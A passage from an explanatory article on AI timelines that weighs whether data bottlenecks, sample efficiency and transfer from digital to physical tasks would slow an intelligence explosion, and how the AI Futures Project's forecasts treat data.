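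Davidson responds that a less efficient learner can make up for poor taste with constant checking, more experiments and a great deal of thinking, though he admits that these would be a major drag on progress. There is some evidence that models are developing taste anyway. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste. The tests used tasks with verifiable answers, so they don't show whether a model can keep its judgement up to date in a field that AI is changing every month.

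Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI training environment company Mechanize, responded to the excitement about recursive self-improvement in 2026 by remarking that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The two limits are more serious in combination. Developers can usually replace missing human data with AI-made data, but only by using chips that experiments also need.

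For example, suppose generating data takes 20% of a company's compute. If losing human data doubles that share to 40%, the company has 60% left for everything else instead of 80%, which is tolerable. If reaching the next level of ability doubles the share again, data takes 80% of the compute and little research can continue. On fixed hardware, the company avoids this only if its models become more efficient at least as fast as the data becomes harder to generate.

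Davidson counts some of these problems, including scale-dependent algorithms, as compute bottlenecks, so his conclusion about data doesn't cover them. He could be right that data won't stop an intelligence explosion even if Barnett is right that something else will.

### Learning every other job

The remaining objections mostly concern the third phase, in which AI that is superhuman at research has to learn everything else. Dwarkesh Patel, co-author of the pretraining experiment, suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of experts doing tasks) in every field.

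That would be true of today's learning algorithms, which Davidson doesn't dispute, but he argues that nobody would use them after an intelligence explosion. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience per occupation. That would be plenty for a new algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person who takes three years to learn the job. But if AI still needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, it would need 3,000 years' worth, ten times what the recordings would provide.

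Patel's position has changed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. This doesn't necessarily contradict his remark about demonstrations, since developers could collect a great many of them in four years.

Davidson lists several ways AI could reach human sample efficiency: better training algorithms, learning from context, synthetic data based on a small real sample, and entirely new approaches. He expects some combination to work, because the human brain shows that such learning is possible. He is unsure about better training algorithms, since it isn't clear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become. He thinks learning from context will require models to store their working memory as internal "thoughts" instead of words.

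Companies might also refuse to hand over their data, which often gives them an edge over competitors. An AI developer could offer more than the data is worth to its owner, but some owners would still gain by refusing to sell. Davidson gives the example of three firms that supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and make $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry's profit would rise to $9. If only two sold, it would rise to $5, but the third firm would have the only scarce ingredient left and could take $4 of that $5. An equal share of the $9 is $3, so each firm does better by refusing if the other two sell.

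Davidson expects deals to happen anyway, such as one where a model trained on a company's data works only for that company. In a competitive industry, a firm that adopted AI would put pressure on its competitors. AI would learn more slowly under these deals than if the data were pooled, but Davidson doesn't estimate how much more slowly.

### From digital tasks to the physical world

Even a highly efficient learning algorithm might be efficient only on the kind of task it was designed on. In an intelligence explosion inside a data centre, AI systems would develop their learning algorithms on digital tasks, many of them simulated. Sceptics doubt that these algorithms would work in a factory or a hospital. Today's models can't represent messy physical settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and they won't be able to until they are trained on such data.

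Davidson replies that people confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for hunting on the savanna, but it can also learn string theory.

These examples support part of the claim. AlphaZero had a perfect simulation of each game, but most physical work has none. The Transformer worked in new fields, but without human-like efficiency. The human example is the strongest because humans are efficient across very different subjects. However, the transfer ran in the opposite direction, since the brain evolved in the physical world and later turned out to be good at abstract problems.

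Davidson also argues that AI companies can test for transfer deliberately, whereas evolution did not select the brain for mathematical ability. Companies could develop an algorithm on coding and maths, then see how quickly it learns an online game, specialised accounting software or a badly designed government IT system. They could discard whatever works only on the original tasks, and use a small number of physical tasks as a final check. This makes a complete failure to transfer less likely. A partial failure would still matter if, for example, the algorithm needed ten times as much practice with real machinery as with software.

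Self-driving cars are the sceptics' main example of what can go wrong. According to Transformer, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the development of these cars followed a self-play path similar to AlphaZero's. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly developers can test and improve them.

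The optimists reply that teenagers learn to drive quickly on the same roads. They argue that self-driving cars took so long to develop because their software learned inefficiently, and that a better learner would need few hours of real driving.

But learning to drive safely is different from proving that a car is safe. If human drivers cause one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe, however quickly the software had learned. Simulation could replace some of those miles if people trusted it. Many physical jobs carry less risk than driving, so the delay from safety testing would vary a lot between industries.

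Both sides accept that some delays would remain even with a better learning algorithm. For example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. The two sides disagree about whether such cases are typical. Optimists think the world could begin to change within months of research being fully automated, while sceptics suggest it could take five years, twenty years or more.

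The example of cars is less relevant to the software loop. AI research also has slow steps, such as large training runs, but a failed experiment doesn't kill anyone, and developers can run many experiments at once. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about driving and surgery even if AI improved itself very quickly inside a data centre.

### How the AI Futures Project treats data

The AI Futures Project published a forecast with much shorter timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

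Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group calculates that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

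They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only the simulations that match the 1.7x figure | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on research per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
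| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Several of the methods rely on evidence from the same company over the same period, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The four simple methods also extend trends, which assumes that whatever produced those trends will continue, including the supply of expert demonstrations and human-built environments. If human data caused part of the recent rise in research taste, extrapolating that rise assumes either that more human data is coming or that AI can replace it.

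The full model converts research effort into software progress and has no separate term for data. Eli Lifland says in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that it "implicitly assumes" data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. So if AI labour makes algorithms improve three times as fast, data in effect improves three times as fast in the model too.

That could make a large difference. Suppose data and algorithms each contributed half of past progress, which is near the low end for data in Patel and Han's experiment. If both sped up threefold, overall progress would too. If only algorithms did, overall progress would be twice as fast as before, or 1.5 times as fast if the gains from data stopped altogether.

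Lifland guesses that modelling data would lengthen the forecasts "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He had made the same point in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), where he moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032. His two main reasons were possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model, but he didn't say how much each contributed. Kokotajlo named data efficiency as one of two limitations of current AI that seemed especially plausible to him, and added that it might reach human level in only a few years.

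The November update kept the same model and selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate. This makes the model consistent with how fast Anthropic was improving in 2026, while people were still supplying data. The match can't show whether the supply of useful data would keep pace once AI had surpassed people.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects mainly to the forecast's second step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman work in every other white-collar field. The model treats this step as another milestone on the same path, though its developers describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence to take longer usually disagree about this step, because they think AI will have to wait for data from fields outside AI research. METR studied only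 how AI affects AI research, so its findings shouldn't change their minds.

Tadepalli also doubts the speed-up behind the first step. If AI really made researchers seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working only about 1.3 times as fast. If Anthropic's figure is similar, AI caused much less of its acceleration than the November forecast assumes.

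In Davidson's own simple model, which the group also consulted, an explosion would lead to superintelligence in about a year. His upper guess for the effect of data problems would make that two years. Data problems that grow over time could add much more, but a forecast that ties data progress to algorithmic progress can't represent them.
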